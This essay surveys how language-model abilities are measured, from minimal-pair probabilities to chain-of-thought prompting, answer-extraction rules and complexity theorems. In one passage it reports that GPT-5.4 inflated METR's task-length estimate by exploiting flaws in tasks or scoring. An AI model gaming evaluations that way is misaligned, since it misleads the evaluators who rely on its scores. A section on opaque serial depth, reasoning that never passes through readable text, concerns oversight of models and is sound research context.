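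They then asked the original question again, adding the human participants' instruction to respond with C for correct or N for not correct. The bias towards "yes" disappeared in every model except text-davinci-002. Both davinci models still performed near chance, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 did better than the people. The results for text-davinci-003 illustrate Hu and Levy's point, because its preferences between sentences were nearly perfect even though its answers about them were nearly useless.

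Dentella and colleagues had anticipated the complaint that the models misunderstood the task. If defenders can reject any test that a model fails, they argued, then nobody can disprove the claim that models have human-like language. That would be a good reply to someone who offered no other test, but the minimal pairs were a test the models could have failed, by assigning higher probabilities to the ungrammatical sentences.

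Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024) made a stronger objection in *Reply to Hu et al*. They argued that people can judge a sentence without seeing the one it is paired with, so a model that knows grammar should have a probability cutoff that separates good sentences from bad ones. In the same data, they found that the best cutoff classified only 60% of sentences correctly for text-davinci-002 and 58% for text-davinci-003, about the same as the models' answers to the original question. They also objected to how the prompted answers were scored. One model had continued a sentence about meeting John and Karen with the letter C, and the researchers had counted this as a correct judgment.

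### Why pairs matter

Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) later explained, in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, why a probability cutoff should fail even if a model has learned the grammar. A sentence's probability depends both on whether it is grammatical and on how likely people are to express its message. GPT-2 gives the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" a higher probability than the grammatical "The moons emerge", presumably because people usually write about one moon.

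Suppose a message m has probability P(m), a writer makes a grammatical error with small probability ε, and there are K possible errors. For a correct sentence s and a version s′ with one error, their assumptions give approximately

log P(s) ≈ log P(m) + log(1 − ε)

log P(s′) ≈ log P(m) + log(1 − ε) + log(ε / K).

Subtracting the second line from the first cancels P(m), the probability of the message, and leaves log(K / ε), which depends only on the error. If the two sentences express different messages, P(m) does not cancel, and its effect can easily be larger than that of the grammar. A model might reasonably assign a higher probability to the ungrammatical "He went to the store herself" than to "Cordelia went to the store herself", because sentences about "he" are much more common than sentences about Cordelia.

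The researchers tested the theory on 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. As they had predicted, the probabilities of the two sentences in a pair were correlated, the differences within pairs correlated with human judgments, and probability did a poor job of separating grammatical from ungrammatical sentences when they were unpaired. The failed cutoff is therefore weak evidence that models lack grammatical knowledge. Leivada and colleagues are still right that people can judge single sentences in a way that raw probability does not reproduce. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) addresses this limit by scoring sentences from the network's internal states instead of its output probabilities.

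*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found extreme preferences for "yes" or "no", depending on the model, among current instruction-tuned and reasoning models. Average accuracy can hide this bias if a model gets nearly all the "yes" items right and nearly all the "no" items wrong, so the study uses the lower of the two accuracies as its baseline.

### Beyond grammar

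Probabilities also show more knowledge of simple facts about the world than stated answers do, at least in the models of 2024. *Elements of World Knowledge (EWOK)* (Ivanova, Sathe and colleagues, 2024) contains 4,374 items about social, physical and spatial relations. In one, a piano is in front of Ali, who turns left or right. If Ali turns left, the piano should end up on the right. A model passes if it gives "The piano is right of Ali" a higher probability after the left turn than after the right turn, and the reverse for "The piano is left of Ali". Each comparison uses the same sentence in two contexts, so the sentence's length and wording cannot determine the result.

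The researchers compared this method with asking the models to rate scenarios from 1 to 5, and with asking which of two contexts fitted a sentence better. Across 20 open models, log-probabilities were more accurate in nearly all cases, even though the questions included two solved examples and the software allowed only valid numbers as answers. The best model reached 80% accuracy by log-probability, compared with 95% for people.

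Some models could barely use the rating scale. MPT-7B scored 73% by log-probability, but gave the right context a strictly higher rating on only 2% of items, evidently because it gave almost everything the same rating. Counting ties as wrong makes this result look worse than it does in the main analysis, which gave half credit for ties, so that a model that always answered "1" would score 50%. Llama 3 70B used the scale better, but still scored only 59% when ties counted as wrong, compared with 78% by log-probability.

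Cho (2026), in *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested implied meaning by applying Hu and Levy's design to inferences such as the one from "The movie is good" to "The movie is not excellent". A good movie could also be excellent, but listeners often assume that the speaker would have said so. In Flan-T5 and Qwen2 models with up to 7 billion parameters, direct probabilities scored lower than questions in almost every case. Some Qwen2 models did very poorly when measured by probability but almost perfectly when asked.

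Neither score is easy to interpret. In the direct test, the expected continuation contains an extra word, "not", which tends to lower its probability regardless of what the model understands. When the models chose between two sentences, the expected answer was option 1, so a model that tended to answer "1" would also have scored almost perfectly. Hu and Levy avoided that problem by averaging over both orders. Cho's results give good reason to doubt that direct probabilities are always the purer measure, but they are weak evidence of which models understand implied meaning.

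### What happened with newer models

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) repeated the grammatical comparison on 21 open models, including Llama 3.1 405B, in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*. They used 1,048 minimal pairs and eight wordings of the question. Both methods gave high accuracy. Models with fewer than 70 billion parameters did better when measured by direct probability, while those with 70 billion or more did better when asked. The original advantage of probabilities seems to depend heavily on how well a model handles questions, as Hu and Frank's account would predict. *Explain-then-Process* (2025) reports that language models, especially small ones, are still better at writing grammatical sentences than at judging whether a sentence is grammatical. When asked to judge a sentence, they often begin by paraphrasing it and lose the feature they need to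 assess.

High accuracy did not mean that the two methods measured the same thing. Song and colleagues found that the agreement between them, measured by Cohen's kappa, was only about 0.25, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The researchers then asked whether a model's answers come from consulting its own probabilities, which would be a form of introspection. If they do, the answers should predict that model's probabilities better than they predict those of a near-identical model, such as one trained in the same way from a different random starting point. Instead, a model's answers predicted a similar model's probabilities about as well as its own, both in this experiment and in a second one on word prediction.

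This result changes Hu and Levy's account of a question as a test of knowledge plus a test of reporting. If a model's answer does not come from its own string probabilities, it is more like the product of separate knowledge about grammar than a faulty report of the knowledge in those probabilities. Song and colleagues conclude that researchers should not treat answers and probabilities as measurements of each other. Even a correct answer about a rule does not establish that the model follows the rule when it writes.

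Others have found signs of introspection in models. *Looking Inward* (2024) reports that models trained to predict their own behavior did so more accurately than other models trained on the same facts about that behavior. Song and colleagues respond that this experiment did not control for how similar the models were, but they acknowledge that larger closed models might behave differently from the ones they tested.

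### From grammar to multi-step problems

Probability measurements suit grammar unusually well. A model's preference for "are" over "is" after "The keys to the cabinet" is simply a higher probability for "are", and the model has nothing more to work out. In the baker's problem, by contrast, the network has to finish a calculation before 65 can become the most likely answer.

Hu and Levy's comparison also can't be made for arithmetic. In grammar, they could compare the model's answer with a more basic quantity, the probability of the sentence in question. For an arithmetic problem, the probabilities after "Answer:" are the direct answer. There is no separate, unreported preference for 65 to measure, and likelihood scoring cannot recover a result the network has not computed.

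Hu and Frank argue that a model's ability to solve a problem lies in its distribution over the next tokens, which is the same whether the model chooses an option or produces an answer. But the distribution stays the same only if the text before the answer does, and written reasoning changes that text.

Comparing the probabilities of correct and intuitive answers can give a misleading measure of reasoning, as Hu and Frank's trick questions show. In one, a chair and a coat together cost $13, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, but $3 comes to mind first. Larger models gave the intuitive answers much higher probability than the correct ones. Small models gave the correct answers slightly higher probability than the intuitive ones, but gave much more probability to other answers altogether. The small models probably hadn't yet learned the intuitive answers, so their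 slight preference for the correct ones isn't good evidence that they reason better.

An evaluator could apply the grammatical method to arithmetic by comparing the probabilities a model assigns to "84 − 19 = 65" and "84 − 19 = 55". This minimal pair would show whether the model can do the subtraction. But when the subtraction is one step in a longer problem, the evaluator has already supplied the 84 and decided what to subtract from it. The comparison therefore doesn't test whether the model can find the steps and connect them, which is often the hard part.

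*Looking Inward* offers some indirect evidence that a model does not work out the result of long writing in a single forward pass. Its models could predict simple properties of their own short replies, but for several properties of longer replies they did no better than guessing the most common behavior. The paper proposes that a model predicts itself by simulating its reply internally, and that a long reply does not fit into one forward pass. If so, a model could reliably reach an answer in writing without giving it a high probability beforehand.

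The distinction between competence and performance may even be a reason to use written reasoning for such problems. Many people fail to process deeply nested sentences, which linguists attribute to limited memory rather than a lack of grammatical knowledge. By the same reasoning, the model in the baker's example has some competence that its direct answer does not show, unless writing out the reasoning supplied that competence. Hu and Levy allow for this, recommending prompts for open-ended responses such as chain-of-thought reasoning and noting that writing out reasoning first can correct a model's errors.

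## What did zero-shot chain-of-thought prompting show, and why do evaluators use it?

Much of the interest in written reasoning goes back to two papers from the first half of 2022. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) added a short worked solution between the question and the answer in each of the usual few-shot examples. Given eight such examples, large models wrote out their own solutions before answering. On GSM8K, this raised the accuracy of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, from 17.9% to 56.9%. Wei, Wang and colleagues concluded that ordinary prompting gives only a lower bound on what a model can do.

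The model might still have picked up the method from the examples. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) replaced the examples with a single sentence.

### One sentence instead of examples

Their procedure runs the model twice:

1. The prompt contains the question, then "A: Let's think step by step." The model continues from there by greedy decoding and produces its reasoning.
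2. The evaluator joins the question, the sentence and the reasoning, and adds a second phrase, such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is". The model continues again, and software takes the first number it finds.

For the baker's problem, the first run might produce the line about 84 rolls and the subtraction, and the second run would only have to produce 65. The second run produces a direct answer to a longer prompt that includes the model's own working. For comparison, the researchers also obtained ordinary direct answers by putting a similar answer phrase straight after the question.

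The experiments covered 17 models and 12 sets of questions, and most of the results came from OpenAI's text-davinci-002. MultiArith, in the table below, is a set of multi-step school word problems. The figures are accuracies in percent.

| Model and method | MultiArith | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002, direct answer | 17.7 | 10.4 |
| text-davinci-002, direct answer after 8 solved examples | 33.8 | 15.6 |
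| text-davinci-002, zero-shot CoT | 78.7 | 40.7 |
| text-davinci-002, CoT after 8 worked examples | 93.0 | 48.7 |
| PaLM 540B, direct answer | 25.5 | 12.5 |
| PaLM 540B, zero-shot CoT | 66.1 | 43.0 |

The chain-of-thought (CoT) gain is accuracy with written reasoning minus accuracy with a direct answer. For text-davinci-002, it was 61 points on MultiArith and 30 on GSM8K. Zero-shot chain-of-thought prompting made little difference to accuracy for small models or on two sets of easier arithmetic problems. On CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge, accuracy fell from 68.8% to 64.6%.

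Some of the other gains came from a badly worded baseline prompt. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, direct answers scored 12.7%, far below the 50% or so expected from guessing, while zero-shot CoT scored 54.8%. When Kojima and colleagues changed the answer phrase to "The answer is", the direct score rose to 54.3% and the gain disappeared. The same change on MultiArith raised the direct score only to 22.7%, against 79.3% for zero-shot CoT, so the main result doesn't depend on the phrase.

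### What the control prompts rule out

Perhaps any extra sentence would have helped, or the model benefited from having a second run. To check, Kojima and colleagues tried 16 different openings on MultiArith with text-davinci-002. These are some of them:

| Kind of opening | Opening | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Encourages reasoning | Let's think step by step. | 78.7 |
| | First, | 77.3 |
| | Let's think | 57.5 |
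| | The answer is after the proof. | 45.7 |
| Misleading | Don't think. Just feel. | 18.8 |
| | Let's think step by step but reach an incorrect answer. | 18.7 |
| | By using the fact that the earth is round, | 9.3 |
| Irrelevant | By the way, I found a good restaurant nearby. | 17.5 |
| | Abrakadabra! | 15.5 |
| | It's a beautiful day. | 13.1 |

Direct answers scored 17.7%, and none of the irrelevant openings beat that. So an opening improves the score only if it gets the model to reason in writing. Neither extra text in the prompt nor a second run explains the gain.

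One of the misleading openings is a poor control because it tells the model to give a wrong answer. A model that reasoned well and followed that instruction would also score badly. The experiment also doesn't show whether the reasoning helped through its content or just its length, since a remark about a restaurant is unlikely to lead to a long calculation.

Wei and colleagues had already tested, with few-shot prompts, whether length alone could explain the benefit of written reasoning. In one version, the model wrote a row of dots before its answer, one for each character in the equation that solved the problem. The dots gave the model more forward passes but contained no useful content. Accuracy stayed at about the level of direct answers, so extra length was not enough, at least for those models.

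### Three readings of the result

Kojima and colleagues described their result as a hint of "untapped" capabilities hidden inside language models. On this reading, the model could already solve the problems but the direct test didn't show it, so a better direct test should close most of the gap. One such test in the table above adds eight solved examples with bare answers, which make it very clear what the evaluator wants. The examples raised text-davinci-002 from 17.7% to 33.8% on MultiArith, so some of the original failure may have been confusion about the task. But the score was still 45 points below zero-shot CoT. This evidence is mostly against the idea that the model could already solve the problems in one forward pass. It could almost certainly already solve them by writing out steps, because nobody had changed the weights.

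Another reading is that the written steps supplied computation that the direct answer lacked. The model works out an intermediate result, such as 84, writes it down, and can then use it as an input. If so, gains should be larger on problems with more steps, and the steps should help only if they come before the answer. Both predictions held in the experiments by Wei and colleagues. On the easiest word problems, which take a single operation, the gain was tiny or negative. When the model wrote its reasoning after the answer, accuracy was about the same as with no reasoning. This last result also counts against the idea that the prompt helps only by reminding the model of relevant knowledge, since the examples contained reasoning either way.

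In another test, models wrote only an equation before the answer. This helped on problems of one or two steps but not much on GSM8K. The models apparently needed ordinary sentences to turn the harder story problems into equations.

A third reading is that "Let's think step by step" makes the model write out its reasoning because, in the training text, that sort of sentence comes before a worked solution. The model may be continuing that pattern rather than following an instruction. If this is right, other ways of opening a worked solution should work just as well. The best evidence is "First,", which contains no instruction but scored within two points of the full sentence.

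*Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (2022) used much the same idea to find a better opening. The researchers collected reasoning that had led to correct answers, and software then searched for the opening that made this reasoning most likely. The search chose a sentence about working the problem out "in a step by step way" to be sure of getting it right. This opening scored 82.0% on MultiArith and 43.0% on GSM8K, 3.3 and 2.3 points higher than the original sentence.

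More than one of these readings can be true at once. The resemblance to worked solutions explains why the model starts writing out steps, which then help because they add computation. The hidden-ability reading conflicts with the added-computation reading only if it holds that the model could also answer directly, without writing out the steps.

### Reasoning that nobody asked for

If the sentence only makes a worked solution more likely, worked solutions should already be among the model's possible replies without it. Wang and Zhou (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*, looked for them by giving base models a question followed only by "A:". They took the ten most likely first tokens and let the model continue from each by greedy decoding.

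In one question, a man buys 16 glasses at $5 each, but every second glass costs only 60% of that price. The correct total is $64. Starting from the most likely first token, PaLM 2 Large immediately answered $60. Starting from the tenth most likely, it began "We can calculate", worked through the discount and reached $64. Another question was whether Nicolas Cage was born in an even or odd year. The model's top-ranked path gave the answer "odd", while a lower-ranked path began with "1964" and correctly identified the year as even.

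An evaluator who doesn't know the answers needs a way to choose among the ten paths. Wang and Zhou measured how sure the model was of each final answer. For an answer of n tokens,

Δ = (1/n) × Σ (p₁ − p₂),

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the most likely and second most likely tokens at each position in the answer. For the glasses, Δ was 0.029 on the direct path to $60 and 0.994 on the path with working. On the first 100 GSM8K questions, the path with the highest Δ contained written reasoning 88% of the time.

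On those 100 questions, choosing the path with the highest Δ gave the right answer 72% of the time. Choosing by mean log-probability per token gave 51%, greedy decoding gave 44%, and choosing by total log-probability gave 37%. The model's confidence in its answer, measured after the reasoning, was a much better guide to whether the answer was right than the probability of the whole reply.

These are the results on the full GSM8K test set, in percent:

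| Method | Mistral 7B | PaLM 2 Large |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 9.9 | 34.8 |
| Most common answer in 10 sampled replies | 12.9 | 40.6 |
| Ten first tokens, chosen by Δ | 25.1 | 63.2 |
| Zero-shot CoT, greedy decoding | 17.5 | 75.1 |

Ordinary sampling helped little because the models strongly preferred to begin with a direct answer.

This is good evidence that the sentence helps by making worked solutions more likely. Worked solutions appeared a few places down the list even though no instruction or example told the model to write out its reasoning. Wang and Zhou go further and say that their method reveals "intrinsic" reasoning abilities, which is fair if that means the ability to reason in writing. Their examples don't show that the model could have answered correctly straight away, because the successful paths included written steps.

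The birth-year questions even suggest that the steps were necessary. PaLM 2 Large answered 57% of them correctly with greedy decoding and 95% with the new method. It could evidently produce most of the birth years, but it had to write the year down before it could reliably classify that year as even or odd.

The effect weakened on artificial puzzles. In one, the model must say whether a coin is still heads up after several people have each flipped it or left it alone. The method raised accuracy from 70% to 94% with two rounds, but only from 48% to 55% with four. The model could find correct paths when a solution took one or two steps, and began to struggle at three or more. Wang and Zhou think that in such cases worked examples teach the model a procedure. So the claim that the model already had the ability fits GSM8K better than unfamiliar puzzles, and a score obtained with worked examples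 may partly reflect what the examples taught.

### Why evaluators let models write

One practical reason to grade written answers is that they resemble ordinary use. OpenAI's *simple-evals*, a public collection of the company's test code, uses zero-shot CoT with simple instructions because this better reflects "performance in realistic usage". Its documentation describes older approaches as carryovers from testing base models and models that were worse at following instructions.

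Written answers also don't require a list of options. For GSM8K, the evaluator needs only the correct number and doesn't have to invent wrong answers.

The strongest argument for letting a model reason before it answers comes from safety testing. Success shows that a model can do a task, but failure may only reflect the particular set-up. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) states that "avoidable under-elicitation is a measurement failure". Suppose a government wants to know whether a model could help an attacker break into a computer network. Poor results from direct answers would offer little reassurance, because an attacker would let the model reason at length.

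The same principle requires much more than written reasoning. OpenAI asks evaluators who make claims about capability to use the strongest set-up that a capable user would reasonably use, including tools, memory and a large token budget. It can be hard to know when a set-up is strong enough. In one test of hacking skills by the UK's AI Security Institute, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at 100 million. OpenAI says evaluators should describe such a result as a lower bound on what the model can do, not as its limit.

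Trying hard to bring out an ability can also produce false successes. METR, an independent evaluator, estimates the longest task, measured in human working time, that an AI agent can complete at a given level of reliability. According to OpenAI, METR's first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had achieved some of its successes by exploiting flaws in the tasks or the scoring. Excluding those successes lowered the estimate to about 6 hours. The asymmetry between success and failure therefore holds only if someone checks that the successes are real.

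### From option letters to written answers

Choosing the option with the highest probability suited MMLU, which mostly tests knowledge. By 2024 the leading models had clustered at 86% to 87% on it, and a new benchmark, MMLU-Pro, made written reasoning the standard method.

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *MMLU-Pro*, built it by discarding MMLU questions that more than four of eight small models got right, adding harder problems in science and mathematics, and raising the number of options from four to as many as ten. (They are a different Wang and Ma from the ones who compared first tokens with written answers.) The prompt contains five worked examples. They also tested some models both ways, with these accuracies in percent:

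| Model | MMLU, direct | MMLU, CoT | MMLU-Pro, direct | MMLU-Pro, CoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.2 | 88.7 | 53.5 | 72.6 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.7 | 86.5 | 48.4 | 63.7 |
| Phi-3 medium | 78.0 | 79.4 | 47.5 | 55.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 66.6 | 62.7 | 31.5 | 35.4 |
| Gemma 7B | 66.0 | 62.4 | 27.0 | 33.7 |

GPT-4o scores about the same on MMLU with either method, but on MMLU-Pro it scores 19 points higher with written reasoning than with direct answers. Written reasoning also widens its lead over Phi-3 medium on MMLU-Pro from 6 points to 17.

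Lambert notes that evaluators no longer had to tell reasoning models to think step by step. Developers had in effect trained the models to do so, three years after the instruction raised one model's score by 61 points. Epoch AI reports that the standard prompt for SimpleBench, a set of 213 multiple-choice questions, includes the instruction, but the version for OpenAI's o-series reasoning models leaves it out.

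Developers' current reports describe a fairly elaborate procedure. For MMLU-Pro, the *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) specifies five worked examples, an instruction to think step by step and end with a set phrase, greedy decoding, a limit of 8,192 tokens, and an ordered list of rules for finding the answer in the reply. RLHF Book's *Lecture 12* observes that popular benchmarks reflect the training practices of their time. Developers now train models to reason at length on problems with checkable answers, and evaluators test them in the same way, so the tests may overstate the abilities that this training targets.

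### What else the score depends on

Scoring a written answer avoids the problems of option length and competing wordings, but the score depends on the prompt, the token budget and the rule for finding the answer.

The wording of the prompt greatly affected early models' accuracy. Accuracy on MultiArith ranged from 45.7% to 78.7% across the openings that encouraged reasoning. *A comparison of chain-of-thought reasoning strategies across datasets and models* (Hebenstreit, 2024) tested direct prompting and nine reasoning prompts on six models, using 198 questions. Scores measured agreement with the correct answers, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. GPT-4 scored 0.71 with direct prompting, 0.80 with "Let's think step by step" and 0.83 with the opening found by software. For Cohere's Command-XL, "Let's think step by step" had no effect, while a prompt to first rephrase the question raised the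 score from 0.26 to 0.42.

Hebenstreit concludes that reasoning prompts significantly improve performance, but averaged over the six models, direct prompting scored 0.49 and "Let's think step by step" scored 0.51, a difference well within the margin of error. The evidence for a gain with GPT-4 looks stronger than the evidence for a general improvement, and the sample is too small to show which prompt works best for each model.

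Better questions can make scores depend less on the prompt. When Wang and colleagues tried 24 reasonable prompts, MMLU scores generally varied by 4 to 5 points, and by as much as 11. MMLU-Pro scores generally varied by about 2 points, and never by more than 4.

A token limit can cut the model off before it finishes. *Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (Jo, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested five reasoning models on MMLU with a limit of 4,096 tokens. The models failed to complete their reasoning on 2.8% to 6.8% of questions, mostly because they had started repeating themselves, so a higher limit may not help much on MMLU. On harder problems, the limit can determine the result, as in the hacking test. Lambert says evaluators should control for the number of tokens when they compare models, and that this is not yet common practice.

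Software can misread the answer in a model's reply. In one example from Kojima and colleagues, a model had to choose the one thing necessary for getting in shape, and replied "B, C, and D". Their software took the first capital letter, so it would count this reply as B, the correct answer. The rules in the *LFM2 Technical Report* make an exception for replies that begin "A: Let's think step by step", because otherwise the software could record the answer as option A.

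Evaluators also differ on what to do when they find no answer in a model's reply. Jo and colleagues count the reply as wrong, while Wang and colleagues pick an option at random, so a model that never answers scores about 10%.

These rules can change which model scores highest. Jo and colleagues applied five of them to the same MMLU replies. Under the strictest, which looks for phrases such as "answer is X", the Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters beat those with 32 and 14 billion. Under a more flexible version of the same rule, the 14-billion model scored highest, followed by the 32-billion and 8-billion models.

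They propose running the model once more on the question, its reasoning and the word "Answer:", then choosing the option with the highest probability. This is essentially the second stage of zero-shot CoT from 2022. It scored 1.2 to 5.0 points higher than the best rule for each model and ranked the three Qwen3 models in order of size. The better evidence for its accuracy comes from people who read 300 replies on which the methods disagreed, because a higher score and a tidier ranking don't prove that a method is more accurate. The extra run matched their judgment far more often than the rules did. It can occasionally give a different answer from the one the model wrote, and the evaluator then scores the new answer instead of the original.

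Because of these choices, a score depends on the procedure as well as the model. With the same weights and the same GSM8K questions, PaLM scored 12.5% with direct answers and 43.0% with zero-shot CoT. It scored 70.1% when Kojima and colleagues had it write several solutions to each problem and took the most common answer. Lambert warns that companies rarely disclose the settings behind their published scores, and advises treating two models as equivalent when a company announces that its model is only slightly ahead of another company's.

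## Does writing out steps reveal an ability or add one?

PaLM's accuracy on GSM8K more than tripled when it wrote out its reasoning, but that gain alone doesn't show whether the writing revealed an ability or added one. Theorists have proved that written steps let a transformer solve problems it otherwise could not, though most of the proofs rely on a widely believed but unproved assumption. The theorems apply to inputs of unlimited length, so they don't show which explanation is right for school word problems, and researchers have had to test those separately.

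### Why writing gives a model more steps

In one forward pass, a transformer processes text through a stack of layers. Each layer takes the numbers that the previous layer produced for every token, mixes in information from other tokens, and passes the results to the next layer. The computer can process all the tokens in a layer at once, so a longer question takes more computation but uses the same number of layers, which is 28 in Qwen2.5-7B. If each step of a calculation needs the result of the step before, the number of layers limits how many steps fit into one forward pass.

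Within a pass, results also move only from lower layers to higher ones. If layer 20 produces the number 84, the layers below it can't use that number during that pass. Once the model writes "84", the next pass reads it as an ordinary input token, and all 28 layers can use it.

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, proposed a way to measure this limit. Opaque serial depth is the longest chain of dependent operations that never passes through something people can read. Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on AI safety, has made the definition more specific and gives this approximation for a standard transformer:

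depth ≈ layers × (4⌈log₂ w⌉ + ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 17),

where w is the number of values the network uses to represent each token, n is the length of the text in tokens, and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. A model with 60 layers, a width of 4,096 and a text of 32,768 tokens has a depth of 60 × (48 + 15 + 17) = 4,800. Doubling the text adds only 60.

Written tokens are readable, so they break the chain of opaque operations. A model that writes for hours therefore has no more opaque depth than one forward pass at the same text length. According to Redwood Research, no open model that reasons in text has an opaque depth above 17,000, and the depth of such models has grown little in recent years. Developers have added sequential computation mainly by letting models write more. Opaque depth is only an upper limit, because a network may have room for a long chain of operations without having learned to use it.

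### Five objects and a long list of instructions

One task is to find the final order of five objects in a row, A to E, after a series of rearrangements. The instruction 2 3 1 4 5 moves the object in place 2 to the front, puts the objects from places 3 and 1 after it, and leaves the last two where they are.

| Instruction | Order afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | A B C D E |
| 2 3 1 4 5 | B C A D E |
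| 1 5 3 4 2 | B E A D C |
| 4 2 3 1 5 | D E A B C |
| 3 1 2 5 4 | A D E C B |

To write each line of the right-hand column, a model needs only the last order it wrote and the next instruction, so every line is equally easy. A list of 10,000 instructions takes longer than a list of four and gives the model more chances to make a mistake.

Without writing out steps, the model has to get from the list of instructions to the final order in one pass. One pass could be enough for some other long lists. For example, the model could find the remainder when the sum of 10,000 single digits is divided by 7 by counting how often each digit occurs and combining the counts. Counting doesn't work for rearrangements, because swapping two instructions can change the result.

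There is a shortcut: combine neighboring instructions in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. All the combining in one round can happen at the same time, so 1,000 instructions take 10 rounds and a million take 20. But the number of rounds still grows with the list, and the number of layers doesn't. Nobody knows a method of reasonable size that needs only a fixed number of rounds. (Five is the smallest number of objects for which this is true. With four or fewer, the problem breaks down into simpler counting problems.)

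### The theorems

Theorists state these limits in terms of circuits, which are networks of simple gates. A circuit's depth is the length of the longest path from input to output. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of some fixed depth can solve for inputs of any length n. The number of gates may grow only as fast as a fixed power of n, and some gates may output the majority value of many inputs. In the class NC¹, gates have at most two inputs, but the depth may grow in proportion to log n, as it does when a circuit pairs up instructions. David Barrington proved in the 1980s that the five-object problem is as hard as any problem in NC¹. If TC⁰ circuits could solve it, TC⁰ and NC¹ would be the same class.

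Most experts believe the classes differ, but *TC0 wires*, an entry in an online list of open problems, still listed the question as open in August 2026. In November, Anthropic published a computer-checked proof that two algebraic classes, VP and VNP, differ. Lance Fortnow's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, explains that the proof doesn't provide a technique for separating traditional complexity classes.

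Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how a transformer's power depends on the number of tokens it writes before answering:

| Tokens written for an input of length n | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| In proportion to log n | Only problems that a computer can solve with memory in proportion to log n |
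| In proportion to n | All regular languages, and nothing beyond context-sensitive languages |
| Up to a fixed power of n | Exactly P, the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

Regular languages are the problems that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can solve by reading its input once. The five-object problem is one of them, since five objects have only 120 possible orders. Context-sensitive languages are a much larger class. The table follows from a more general result. If CoT(t) is the set of problems that transformers can solve by writing about t tokens, then

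TIME(t) ⊆ CoT(t) ⊆ TIME(t² + n²),

leaving out logarithmic factors on the right. In other words, a transformer can carry out t steps of a simple computer (a Turing machine) by writing about t tokens, and a Turing machine can imitate the transformer in roughly t² + n² steps.

These results assume that the number of layers stays fixed as the input grows, and that the precision of the network's numbers grows with the logarithm of the text's length. The left-hand side also requires an idealized form of attention (the mechanism that mixes information between tokens) and a slightly generalized version of the usual step that rescales a layer's inputs.

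In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) made the arithmetic more realistic by giving every number a fixed number of digits and rounding after each addition, as real hardware does. With this arithmetic, a fixed-depth transformer that answers directly is limited to AC⁰, a smaller class without majority gates. No circuit in AC⁰ can tell whether a long string of bits contains an odd number of 1s, and this limit doesn't depend on any unproved assumption.

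With T written steps, the same kind of transformer can solve any problem that a circuit with T gates can. The proof uses one token per gate. At each step, attention finds the values of the gate's two inputs, either in the question or among the tokens already written, and the rest of the layer computes the gate's output, which becomes the next token. Each written result is fed back into the first layer, so the number of layers doesn't limit the depth of the circuit. The width w has to grow with log n so that the network can tell positions in the text apart. The theorem also allows different weights for every input length, so it doesn't show that one model can handle them all.

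Li and colleagues prove that a transformer with fixed depth, fixed precision and width proportional to log n can solve the five-object problem by writing about n steps. If TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, a fixed-depth transformer that writes no steps must fail on long enough lists, even if its width can grow as a power of n and its precision with log n.

Very short reasoning adds almost nothing in this theory. Suppose a model writes ten tokens, each either 0 or 1. A wide circuit can check all 1,024 possible texts in parallel and keep the one the model would have written. In general, if the number of written tokens grows only as log n, the number of possible texts grows only as a power of n, so a fixed-depth circuit can still check them all.

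*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reports that essentially all known results about transformers without a chain of thought tend to place them inside TC⁰, so the limit on direct answers doesn't depend on the details of one proof. With a chain of thought of unlimited length, transformers can simulate any Turing machine.

Li and colleagues also trained small transformers from scratch on the five-object problem. Without written steps, accuracy was mostly around 20%, the same as guessing among five possibilities. Models that learned to write the running order did well. Written steps also give a model more to learn from, which might have explained the difference, so the researchers trained other models to predict every intermediate order while reading the list, but didn't let them read their predictions back. These models had the same information during training and still did much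 worse than the models that wrote the order out, especially when they had few layers.

### What the theorems leave open

A theorem shows that fixed-depth transformers must fail on some inputs once the inputs are long enough, but it doesn't establish how long that is or how many inputs they will get wrong. The baker's problem has only two steps, which a network with dozens of layers can handle. Even 1,000 rearrangements take only ten rounds of pairing, so a deep network might have enough layers for them. The positive results show that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them.

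Chen, Peng and Wu proved in 2024, without any unproved assumption, that a transformer with a given number of layers must fail at a certain task of chaining functions together if the prompt is long enough. Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, calculated how long the prompt must be for real models. For Qwen2.5-7B, failure is guaranteed only for prompts of at least about 10 to the power of 10³⁴ tokens, while prompts in common benchmarks have a few hundred or a few thousand. If models do poorly on GSM8K when they answer directly, the theorem can't be the reason, though it may suggest where to look for one.

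### Accuracy by number of steps

Kurtulush looked for the same pattern at ordinary lengths, using two Qwen2.5 models and Llama 3.1 8B. For direct answers, Kurtulush prompted the models to give only the answer and cut replies off after 32 tokens, or 64 for competition mathematics. For written reasoning, the limit was 2,048 tokens. Each test used 800 questions. In every model, the CoT gain was between 54 and 68 points on GSM8K and the mathematics problems, and between 0 and 4.6 points on MMLU and ARC-Challenge.

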